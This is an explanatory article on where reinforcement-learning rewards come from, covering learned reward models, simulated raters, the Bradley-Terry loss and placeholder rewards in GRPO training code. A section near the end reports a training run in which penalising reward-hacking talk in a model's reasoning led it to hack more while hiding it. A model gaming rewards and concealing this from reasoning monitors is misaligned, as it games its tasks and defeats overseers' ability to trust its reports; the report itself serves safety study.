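# Simulated reward signals and reward models learned from human preferences

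## Where a reward signal can come from

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule called the reward function turns what it did into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the system being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. A policy may control a robot, play a game or write a chatbot's answers. Designers use the reward to express what they want the policy to do, and they can produce it in several ways. Some ask people to judge the policy's behaviour, but many use a program or another model instead, especially while a method is still in development.

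### The training loop

Take the walker, a simulated two-legged robot that researchers use as a test task. At each moment the policy receives the positions and speeds of the robot's joints and sends back forces for its motors. The simulator works out where the body ends up, and the reward function scores the result. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the walker's reward as a sum that researchers designed by hand, with credit for staying up, credit for moving forward and a deduction for effort. After a batch of such steps the algorithm changes the policy slightly and the loop starts again. The quantity it tries to raise is the expected return:

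$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less than earlier ones. The task fixes the states, the actions and the physics, but someone has to supply $R$.

A chatbot fits the same scheme. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) describe the state as the user's prompt plus the text written so far, and the action as the next token, a word or piece of a word. The next state is the old text with that token added, so there is no physics to simulate. Often the only reward comes when the answer is complete.

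Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely available training program, describes one way to update a model using rewards. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and a reward function scores them. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread of the scores. The update then makes answers with positive adjusted scores more likely and those with negative ones less likely. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer becomes more likely. If all four earn the same score, every adjusted score is zero, so the reward doesn't favour any answer to that prompt.

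### Goals that a program can score, and goals that it cannot

Some goals come with a score attached. An Atari game keeps one already. A maths problem with a known answer is nearly as easy, and Hugging Face prints a function of a few lines that finds the model's boxed answer, compares it with the stored one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (The function compares characters, so "0.5" earns nothing where the stored answer is "1/2".)

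Other goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows which function of pixels and joint angles amounts to a clean table. A designer could reward the robot for every crumb that disappears from the camera's view, but it would get the same reward for sweeping the crumbs under a plate, which a person watching would notice at once. The same team taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by having a person watch pairs of short clips and pick the better one in each. This took 900 comparisons, gathered in less than an hour.

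People cannot score everything a policy does, because training may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So Christiano's team trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict the human choices, and used its scores as the reward. They trained it using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. With the reward model, the team could train policies while people judged less than 1% of what the policies did.

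Many requests to chatbots fall somewhere between the maths problem and the backflip. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the current compromise for open-ended tasks, in which a language model judges a response against each criterion in a rubric and the results are combined into one number. The drawback is that the reward depends heavily on the judge.

Whatever its source, the reward that training increases is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for the actual goal. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the term for reward models, but it applies equally to programmed checks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a run in which a model wrote code in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and earned reward according to how far the code got through the checker. By the end of training,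 the average reward had reached 0.752 on the training problems but had fallen from a peak of 0.581 to 0.539 on held-out problems. The paper notes that these checker scores don't measure whether the programs did what the original task descriptions asked.

Experimenters measure how far a proxy has diverged by comparing it with the ground-truth reward, which is the reward the experiment defines as correct. In game experiments, this is usually the game's score. The ground-truth reward need not match what anyone wants. For example, the driving game Enduro awards points for overtaking, but Christiano and colleagues also trained a policy to stay exactly level with the other cars, which earns a poor score. When training optimizes a proxy too hard, the proxy can keep rising while the ground-truth reward falls. Researchers call this stage overoptimization.

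### From dummy function to human rater

The simplest source of reward is a placeholder function that lets training code run. An older version of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* opened with one, under the comment "Dummy reward function for demonstration purposes". It rewarded the model for the number of different letters in its answer. This isn't a useful goal for a chatbot, but a developer who sees the number rise during training knows that the rewards are affecting the model.

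A reward signal can come from a program that checks whether an answer is correct, which provides real information about the task. This method is used for problems where right and wrong are settled in advance, and it is now a major part of training models to reason. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ran the programs it wrote against test cases and checked its mathematical solutions, without using a reward model at that stage. They added preference-based training later to improve the model's language.

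A simulated teacher is a program that takes the place of a human rater. It looks up the ground-truth reward of two clips and reports which clip has the higher total. Researchers use it to test methods of learning from comparisons. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built a set of these teachers for robot tasks, some perfect and some with deliberate faults, such as giving the wrong answer 10% of the time.

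Text has no built-in score, so researchers who want one use a large model as the rater. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, as the ground truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same method in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter model labeling 300,000 comparisons. Another kind of rater is an LLM annotator, a general language model prompted to choose the better of two responses. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used 13 of them to imitate a pool of crowdworkers. Developers also use LLM annotators to train models they plan to release.

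Human raters come last because they cost the most and the other raters are imitations of them. They are used for goals that exist only in people's judgement. Christiano's contractors read one or two sentences about each task, then spent between half an hour and five hours comparing clips, making one comparison every three to five seconds.

### The form of a reward and the source of its information

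What computes a reward is a separate matter from where its information came from. A reward function may be code that somebody wrote or a trained network, and the information in it may come from a program, another model or people. The trainer that Hugging Face documents accepts a written function, a trained reward model or a list that mixes them, and adds up their scores. The update receives the scores as plain numbers, one for each answer, with no record of their origin.

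A reward model can learn entirely from simulated labels, without any person judging anything. Its training data are pairs of behaviours, each labelled to show which is better, and the training calculation is the same whether a person or a program chose the label. Christiano and colleagues used simulated labels in the paper best known for using human raters. On each robot task, they trained once with 700 human labels, and separately with 350, 700 and 1,400 labels that a program generated from the task's own reward.

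| Source of the information | The reward is a written function | The reward is a trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A program | An Atari game's own score | Comparisons from the simulated teachers of Lee and colleagues |
| Another model | Reward code written by a language model, a practice Yu and colleagues describe | Comparisons from the gold reward model of Gao and colleagues |
| People | The walker's hand-designed reward | Comparisons from the contractors of Christiano and colleagues |

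Some reward signals don't fit any of these rows. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) mentions work in which an off-the-shelf language model supplies the reward directly during training. That model is neither a written function nor a network trained on comparisons. The rows are also less distinct than they look, since people wrote the Atari games, including their scoring rules.

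A reward signal can also come from people indirectly. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses a "human feedback simulator", a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Given two responses, the simulator scores each one, converts the scores into a probability and draws a choice at random with that probability. The resulting labels are artificial, because no person saw the responses being judged, but it is useful to add that the simulator learned from human feedback.

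The field's terms don't consistently identify where a reward comes from. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual names: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), from AI feedback (RLAIF) and with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLHF and RLAIF name a source, but RLVR refers to a property of the task, namely that a program can check the answer. "Reward model" is even less specific. Yu and colleagues use it for any reward function, including the walker's hand-written one, while writers on language models mostly mean a trained network. Even in that narrower sense, the term doesn't specify who did the labelling.

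### Why developers simulate, and what they give up

Cost is an obvious reason to simulate preferences, though the saving depends on the task. Dubois and colleagues paid $6 per thousand simulated judgements of text and put human annotation at 50 times that, or about $300. Christiano and colleagues had estimated that 5,000 human labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or roughly $7 per thousand, but their raters were watching clips of one or two seconds, and reading two answers to a question takes longer. Simulation also saves human time. Aouad and colleagues used 300,000 comparisons for one dataset, which would take 300 hours of human work even at the clip-watchers' pace of about a thousand labels an hour.

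Simulation also makes experiments repeatable. Reinforcement learning results vary with the random seed, so careful researchers run each experiment several times. That is harder with human raters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the robot-task curves for simulated labels average five runs, while each curve for human labels comes from a single run, and one of those is irregular because a contractor strayed from the labelling schedule. *CueLearner* (2025), a robotics paper, calls human annotators impractical for the number of runs it needed. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) also gives reproducibility as a reason for simulating its raters.

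The best scientific reason to use a simulated rater is that the reward function behind its choices is known, whereas a person's can't be observed directly. With a simulated teacher, Lee and colleagues could divide the return of a policy trained on comparisons by the return of one trained on the ground-truth reward, which showed how much was lost by learning from comparisons. This suits research that aims to produce a method. Dubois and colleagues say explicitly that they used simulated data to find out which training methods work best and then apply what they learned to human data, not to train a good model on the simulated data.

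Real raters make mistakes, disagree with one another and change their minds, so a method tuned on a perfect simulated teacher may do badly with them. Adding random errors to the simulation helps, but developers have to guess how people err. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* argues that its simulator is much larger than the models in training, and that its choices are therefore complex enough for the results to carry over to people. That seems reasonable, but complex choices can still differ from human ones. *CueLearner* tested its method more directly, by having a real navigation robot learn from human feedback at the end of the study.

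People can also contribute information that the task's own reward lacks. On Ant, a four-legged robot task, the policy trained on human labels clearly beat the one trained on the simulated teacher's labels, even when scored on the task's own reward. Christiano's team attributed this to asking the raters to favour clips in which the robot was "standing upright", which turned out to be a useful hint.

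The more serious limit is that a simulated teacher needs a ground-truth reward, so it can only teach goals that someone has already written as a reward function. The backflip had no such reward, so the team had to watch the clips themselves.

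## How a reward model is learned from human comparisons

To teach the backflip, Christiano and colleagues had to turn their own judgement into a reward. Their 2017 algorithm ran three processes at once. The first was the usual training loop, with the reward model supplying the reward. The second cut clips from the robot's recent movements and showed them to a person in pairs. The third kept refitting the reward model to all the choices made so far. Chatbot developers still follow this cycle, but in large batches.

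### From a pair of clips to a trained policy

The first clips come from an untrained policy. The rater can pick the better of two clips, call them equal, or say they can't be compared. A program drops the pairs that the rater couldn't compare and stores the rest with a number for each clip. If the rater chose one, the better clip gets 1 and the other gets 0. If they tied, each gets 0.5.

Raters needed a while just to understand what was happening in very short clips, whereas for longer clips the judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The team therefore used clips of one or two seconds, the shortest for which judging time grew this way.

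People compared clips instead of scoring them because they found it much easier to compare consistently. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons also did much better than one trained on the clips' exact total rewards, even when a program supplied the labels. This was probably because the totals varied so much in size. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

The reward model was an ensemble, usually of three networks. Each learned from its own random resample of the comparisons, and the algorithm put their outputs on a common scale and averaged them. To choose which pairs of clips to show people, the program drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions differed most. The team called this selection method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

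The reward model needs new comparisons throughout training because the policy soon reaches situations that the earlier comparisons don't cover. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start, some Pong policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally over and over. The reward model had captured only part of what makes a good game. In its main experiments, the team therefore collected comparisons throughout training, at a decreasing rate.

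### The Bradley-Terry formula and the loss

If $r(A)$ is the reward model's total score for clip A, the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a person prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and the formula predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. Training then compares this prediction with what the rater did, using the cross-entropy loss:

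$$L = -\sum_{(A,B)} \left[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\right]$$

$\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two stored numbers, so for a clear choice the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that choice. If the rater picks A, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss, which widens the gap when the rater's choice matches the prediction and narrows it when it doesn't.

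Surprising answers have more effect. In this example, a vote for B narrows the gap with a strength of 0.73, while a vote for A widens it with a strength of only 0.27. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, these effects cancel and the gap stays at 1. The gap therefore reflects how often people chose one behaviour over the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

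Christiano's team changed the formula to assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time. In the example this lowers the predicted preference only from 73% to 71%, but it makes a large difference when one clip is much better than the other. Under the plain formula, the predicted chance of a rater choosing a far worse clip approaches zero, so one mistaken answer can produce an enormous loss. With the assumption, that chance never falls below 5%, and the loss from a single answer never exceeds about 3.

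### How language-model developers do it now

For a chatbot, the two behaviours are usually two answers to the same prompt. According to Lambert, a developer typically hires a data vendor and agrees on detailed written instructions, and the vendor's raters then talk to the model and mark which of two answers they prefer. Raters often use a graded scale, such as five points from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training the reward model.

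The answers people compare should come from the model in training or a closely related one, for much the same reason that Christiano's team kept collecting clips. Each round of collection is much slower, though. A smaller contract of about $500,000 might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and developers expect to discard much of the early data. Meta collected the data for Llama 2, its 2023 model, in 14 stages.

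The reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts such a layer on a 72-billion-parameter model and trains it with the Bradley-Terry loss for one pass through the data, since longer training gave worse results. *RLBFF* (2025) also stops after one pass, because these models are known to overfit beyond it, meaning they start to fit quirks of the training examples.

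Many projects now skip the human labelling. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an existing open reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and took only the prompts from a public dataset of human preferences. People were still involved at an earlier stage, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes training the series on 26 million pairs that people and AI systems curated together. Other projects have changed the form of the judgement. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes its verdict as text, to compare every pair of answers to a prompt, so eight answers would need 28 comparisons.

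The Bradley-Terry formula is an odd fit for this kind of data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that it was made for games between many players and ask why it should work for chatbots. A chess player's rating is based on many games against many opponents, but raters compare each answer with very few others, and never with answers to a different prompt. An answer's score therefore depends mostly on what the network has learned from similar answers.

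### What comparisons leave undetermined

The prediction depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss, so human choices can't determine where zero belongs. Christiano's team dealt with this by shifting the rewards to an average of zero before training the policy.

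Scores are even less constrained for chatbots, because raters compare answers to the same prompt. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would leave every prediction unchanged, so an answer that scores 5 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 3 on another. A high score also doesn't mean that people liked the answer. In one of the datasets that *Rufus-Air* examined, the reward model gave high scores to both the preferred and the rejected answers.

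Multiplying the scores does change the predictions. Doubling a gap of 1 raises the predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer from 73% to 88%. But the right size for the gap depends on how consistently people choose that answer, which isn't the same as how much better it is. Nearly everyone would prefer a correct sum to the same sum with a small slip, so the gap would be large even if the slip hardly mattered.

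Whether an unknown constant does any harm depends on the task. Hugging Face's trainer removes it when it subtracts the group's average. In a task that can end early, however, the constant can change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. The best policy is to go straight to the goal, but if every step earned 1 point instead, the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever. Comparing clips of equal length doesn't reveal which of these two rewards is correct, since the constant adds the same amount to both clips. The team found that the standard method performed catastrophically in grid-world tasks that ended at a goal unless they corrected for this.

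Perfectly consistent raters would also cause a problem, because their comparisons would show the order of the outcomes but not how far apart they are. Suppose the choice is between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A rater who sees only the outcomes and always prefers the higher reward would rank winning first, the safe option second and losing third in both cases. A little inconsistency helps because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the frequency of each choice shows how far apart the outcomes are.

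### Outcome or quality of decision

So far, the rater's choice has depended on the total reward within each clip. Researchers call this total the partial return, because it covers only part of what the agent does. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge something else, namely how far the behaviour fell short of the best that the agent could have done. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results, they define it as

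$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the clip, $r_t$ is the reward at each step and $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that an agent could still collect from state $s$ onward.

Imagine an agent five steps from its goal that loses 1 point per step, so its best possible total is −5. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal and loses 2 points. It needs at least 3 more steps, so its best possible total is still −5 and the regret is 0. In the second clip it takes two steps away and also loses 2 points, but it now needs at least 7 more steps, so its best possible total is −9 and the regret is 4. Most people would surely choose the first clip, but the partial returns are equal, so the partial-return account predicts an even split among raters. The same formula with regret in place of partial return, and less regret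 counting as better, predicts that 98% will choose the first clip.

Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts on real choices using a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid of ten by ten squares. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50. Each move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick road, while a coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk learned these values as dollar amounts and practised driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

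On choices that neither account had been fitted to, the partial-return account had a cross-entropy loss of 0.62 and the regret account 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. These losses mean that the partial-return account gave people's actual choices a probability of about 54% on average, and the regret account about 57%. Regret therefore fits better, but neither account predicts individual answers well.

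The regret account was more useful when data were scarce. The researchers split the choices into small training sets and learned a reward from each. With roughly 18 to 90 choices per set, assuming regret led to near-optimal driving more often than assuming partial return. With about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had added a second batch of pairs specifically to help partial return, so the comparison wasn't biased against it.

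This evidence is limited because it comes from one small game in which the raters knew exactly what everything was worth. The regret account also assumes that raters can recognise good play, which is harder in a field where they have little expertise. And people can care about luck as well as judgement. Under the regret account, buying a lottery ticket was a mistake even if it won, but a rater who sees the winnings may disagree.

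*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) shows that if people judge by regret, standard training learns an approximation of the optimal advantage instead of a reward. The optimal advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. Treating it as a reward does surprisingly little harm. If the learned values are exact, the best action in each state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so a policy that maximises them still behaves optimally. It may even learn faster, because it gets immediate feedback on each action. When the values are only approximate, errors can push the policy towards ending a task too soon or never ending it, the same problem that the unknown constant causes.

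The same paper applies this to chatbots. Standard training treats each reply as a complete task and leaves out its effect on the rest of the conversation, which seems strange for a system that people talk to at length. It makes more sense under the regret account, because raters already consider where the conversation is likely to go when they judge a reply. The training calculation is the same under both accounts, so its success can't show which one is right.

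### Raters' beliefs and training

A rater who thinks about what happens after the clip must assume something about how the agent will act. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly. If a rater prefers it because they wrongly expect perfect driving, a car trained on that preference may go over the edge.

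To see whether such beliefs affect people's answers, the researchers showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 46 in each group, using only the answers that participants were extremely confident about.

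People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving slightly more than people who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015), but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The study therefore shows that beliefs about the agent can change preferences, but not that raters normally start with wrong beliefs.

The researchers also simulated raters with wrong beliefs about how often the agent makes mistakes, using a small grid with a cliff. When the agent moved at random half the time, its average return was −7.36 with labels from a rater who expected this, compared with −8.45 when the rater assumed perfect play. An accurate belief gave the best result at three of the four error rates they tried. The exception was 10%, where the agent did better when the rater assumed it made no mistakes. The researchers advise showing raters typical examples of the current policy's behavior.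 Showing only its best or worst moments would manipulate the labels.

Developers can also influence how people answer without changing what those people want. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) returned to the delivery game and tried to get raters to judge routes by either partial return or regret. Some raters saw each route's partial return or regret on the screen, and others learned how to calculate it. Others were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?"

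| What changed for the raters | People in each group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number appeared on the screen | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Lessons, then choices in the same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Lessons, then choices in a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| A reworded question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slightly, but not significantly |

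Showing people the number is impractical because it requires the reward that the developer is trying to learn. Lessons and reworded questions could be used in practice, but most of the groups that received them had only nine or ten people. The researchers suspect that the regret lessons didn't carry over to the second game because calculating regret and then learning new rules tired people. In a further experiment with random events, a question meant to encourage a third way of judging significantly shifted people towards regret instead.

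Raters who follow their training more closely don't guarantee a better reward, either. The learned reward improved in most of the experiments, but training raters in partial return made it worse in the original game. The researchers attributed this to the information that partial return leaves out. The wording of the question and the raters' prior training help shape a preference dataset, but a record of the choices alone doesn't include them.

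### What people add to a programmed reward

As with the upright robot on Ant, people can bring knowledge that a task's own reward lacks. In the driving game Enduro, a policy that explores at random seldom overtakes, so it rarely earns the points it would learn from. Christiano's raters tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, and the policy that learned from them beat one trained on the game's own score with a standard algorithm. Human labels were usually a little less effective than the same number of simulated ones. The cautious answers in the driving study came from similar knowledge. No car in the clips broke the law, but people know that driving fast can lead to a crash.

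This also means that developers don't have to list every requirement in advance. A person comparing two answers to a medical question may reject one for being cruel, even if the instructions mention only accuracy. But raters can object only to what they notice. The standard robot tasks deduct points for using a lot of force, and Christiano's team removed that deduction because people can't see force in a video. On the Atari game Qbert, where short clips are confusing, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level. Raters also have preferences that no developer asked for. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain kinds of formatting and flattery, and reward models learn these too.

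Human comparisons also contain disagreement between raters, which comparisons generated from a single programmed reward do not. Standard reward models lose most of this information. If half the raters strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, the best-fitting difference between the two answers' rewards is zero, the same as if every rater were indifferent.

The disagreement may not be about values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, so two people who want the same things from a chatbot could still give opposite answers. Other raters may have no opinion and choose something because the task requires it. The paper draws on decades of survey research in which people gave nearly random answers when asked the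 same political question months apart. It accepts that many chatbot comparisons are easier than those questions, especially when one answer is clearly better.

To find out how much this matters, the researchers looked for inconsistent raters in two existing datasets. Leaving out the most inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had only added random noise, the averages should have moved much less. But consistency checks will miss someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative", and the only way to discover the misunderstanding may be to ask what they thought the word meant.

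## Placeholder and random rewards in building and testing training code

Human comparisons are too expensive to use on training code that may not work, so developers can run the code with a placeholder reward before collecting any. They can calculate by hand the score it should give any answer, and they can check from the policy's outputs whether training is raising that score. Neither check is possible with a reward model trained on human choices, so if the policy fails to improve, the fault may lie with the raters, the reward model or the code.

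### What a placeholder reward tests

Suppose a program scores four answers correctly but attaches the scores to the wrong answers. Nothing crashes and the logged average is accurate, but the policy is learning from noise. Or suppose a reversed sign makes high-scoring answers less likely. On a hard task, a developer could easily mistake either fault for slow progress. A placeholder reward makes both faults much easier to see, because the policy fails to learn a rule that should be easy.

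The GRPO documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's training library, once opened with a dummy reward function that has "unique letters" in its name but counts unique characters. "The sky is blue." earns 12, for ten letters, the space and the full stop, and a capital T counts separately from a small one. Hugging Face has since replaced this function with one that checks answers to maths problems, so people who copy the example no longer risk leaving a placeholder in finished work.

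The documentation also shows how to test a reward function before any training. One function rewards long answers by counting tokens, and another by counting characters. For the completions " blue." and " in the sky.", the first returns 2 and 4, and the second returns 6 and 12. Checking this takes seconds, while the example training run takes about a day on eight GPUs.

Confusing the two units causes trouble in Hugging Face's *Implementing GRPO in TRL*, a lesson for beginners. It includes a function that favours answers of a set length:

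$$r = -|20 - \text{length}|$$

The lesson describes the target as 20 tokens, but with plain text the code counts characters. TRL logs the average length in tokens, and 20 characters of English make about five tokens. In a successful run, the reward would therefore approach 0 while the logged length settled near 5, and a developer who watched only the reward wouldn't notice the mistake.

With a chat dataset, TRL passes the function each answer as a list containing one message. The function counts messages instead of text, so every answer has a length of 1 and gets a reward of −19, and the policy learns nothing. TRL logs the fraction of answers in groups where all the rewards are the same, which would be 1 here.

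### One GRPO update by hand

Suppose the function counts tokens correctly and the policy writes four answers to a prompt, with lengths of 20, 25, 30 and 45 tokens. Their rewards are 0, −5, −10 and −25, and the average is −10. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, the adjusted score that the update uses:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The rewards differ from the average by 10, 5, 0 and −15. The squares of these differences are 100, 25, 0 and 225, which average 87.5. The standard deviation is the square root of 87.5, or about 9.35.

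| Length in tokens | Reward | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 1.07 |
| 25 | −5 | 5 | 0.53 |
| 30 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | −25 | −15 | −1.60 |

The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two shortest answers and lowers the probability of those in the longest. The 30-token answer is ten tokens too long, but its reward is average for the group, so the update doesn't push its tokens either way. If all four answers had been over 100 tokens long, the shortest would still have had a positive advantage. The policy's answers get close to 20 tokens only after many of these comparisons.

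A developer who compares these figures with a program's output may find 0.93, 0.46, 0 and −1.39 instead. Some software divides the sum of the squares by three, one less than the number of answers, which makes the standard deviation larger. The difference isn't a fault, because it scales every advantage in the group by the same factor.

The example also shows how a program spreads an advantage over an answer's tokens. The original GRPO formula averaged over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. It would give each token in the 20-token answer a push of 0.013 and each token in the 45-token answer a push of −0.009. The 45-token answer is the worst and has the largest advantage in absolute terms, but its length reduces the penalty on each token. Hugging Face's trainer avoids this by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, here 120, so the pushes become 0.009 and −0.013.

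### What a successful run proves

If the answers settle at around 20 tokens, the developer knows that the program scores them correctly, matches the scores to the right answers and updates the policy in the right direction. If the logged length agrees with the actual length of the answers, the length logging works too. None of this is evidence that 20 tokens is a good length, or that the policy would improve on a task people care about.

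A length rule is also an easy test because answers usually differ in length, so nearly every group contains the differences in reward that the update needs. When the reward is for correctness, some groups on difficult maths problems may have no such differences because every answer is wrong. Testing with a length rule also can't reveal faults in code the rule doesn't use, such as the code that extracts a boxed answer or loads a reward model.

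### A sentiment classifier as the reward

A developer can test more of the code by using a trained network whose scores are easy to check by reading the text it scored. Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews* does this with GPT-2, a small, older language model. GPT-2 receives the first few words of a real film review and continues it. A second network, trained on reviews labelled positive or negative, scores the text, and its raw score for "positive" is the reward.

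The example begins with a check that higher classifier scores mean more positive text. "This movie was really good!!" scores 2.56, and the same sentence with "bad" in place of "good" scores −2.73. After about two hours of training on one GPU, the average score of 16 sample reviews had risen from 0.16 to 1.69, and the median from −0.55 to 2.48.

The same classifier supplied the reward and the final scores, so these figures show only that training raised the classifier's scores. But a reader can easily tell whether the reviews have become more positive. The training also penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, to discourage it from replacing normal English with odd phrases that happen to score well.

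Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues also used a sentiment classifier to generate preference data. Their 2023 paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one experiment, the policy again continued the openings of film reviews. The researchers sampled several continuations of each opening and used the classifier's scores to label the preferred one in each pair. They also used the classifier as the ground truth for evaluating the trained policies, plotting its score against KL divergence.

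At the same divergence, DPO reached higher scores than the older algorithm PPO, even when PPO received the classifier's scores directly. This was a fair test of how well each method optimised a known reward, but not of how well either learns from people.

### A penalty on the wrong text

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, which adds another place where a reward can go wrong. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns reward without doing the task properly.

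The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in hacking terms.

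Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. To catch this kind of mistake before training, a developer could write two outputs with identical final answers, mention a shortcut in the reasoning of only one, and check that both get the same reward. A placeholder reward, such as a length rule, would also work. If the rule is supposed to apply only to the final answer but the reasoning gets shorter too, the program is probably scoring the wrong text.

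### Random and wrong rewards as controls

If training code mistakenly shuffles scores among the answers, any reward becomes random. A rule that rewards answers near 20 tokens would soon expose the error, because answer lengths wouldn't settle near that target. A maths benchmark might not expose it, because in 2025 researchers found that one widely used model got better at maths even when trained on random rewards.

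In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter maths model, with several rewards that should have been useless. One reward gave each answer 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its content. Under GRPO, the advantages from this reward average zero for both right and wrong answers. Random rewards therefore work as a control, because any consistent improvement must come from something other than information in the reward.

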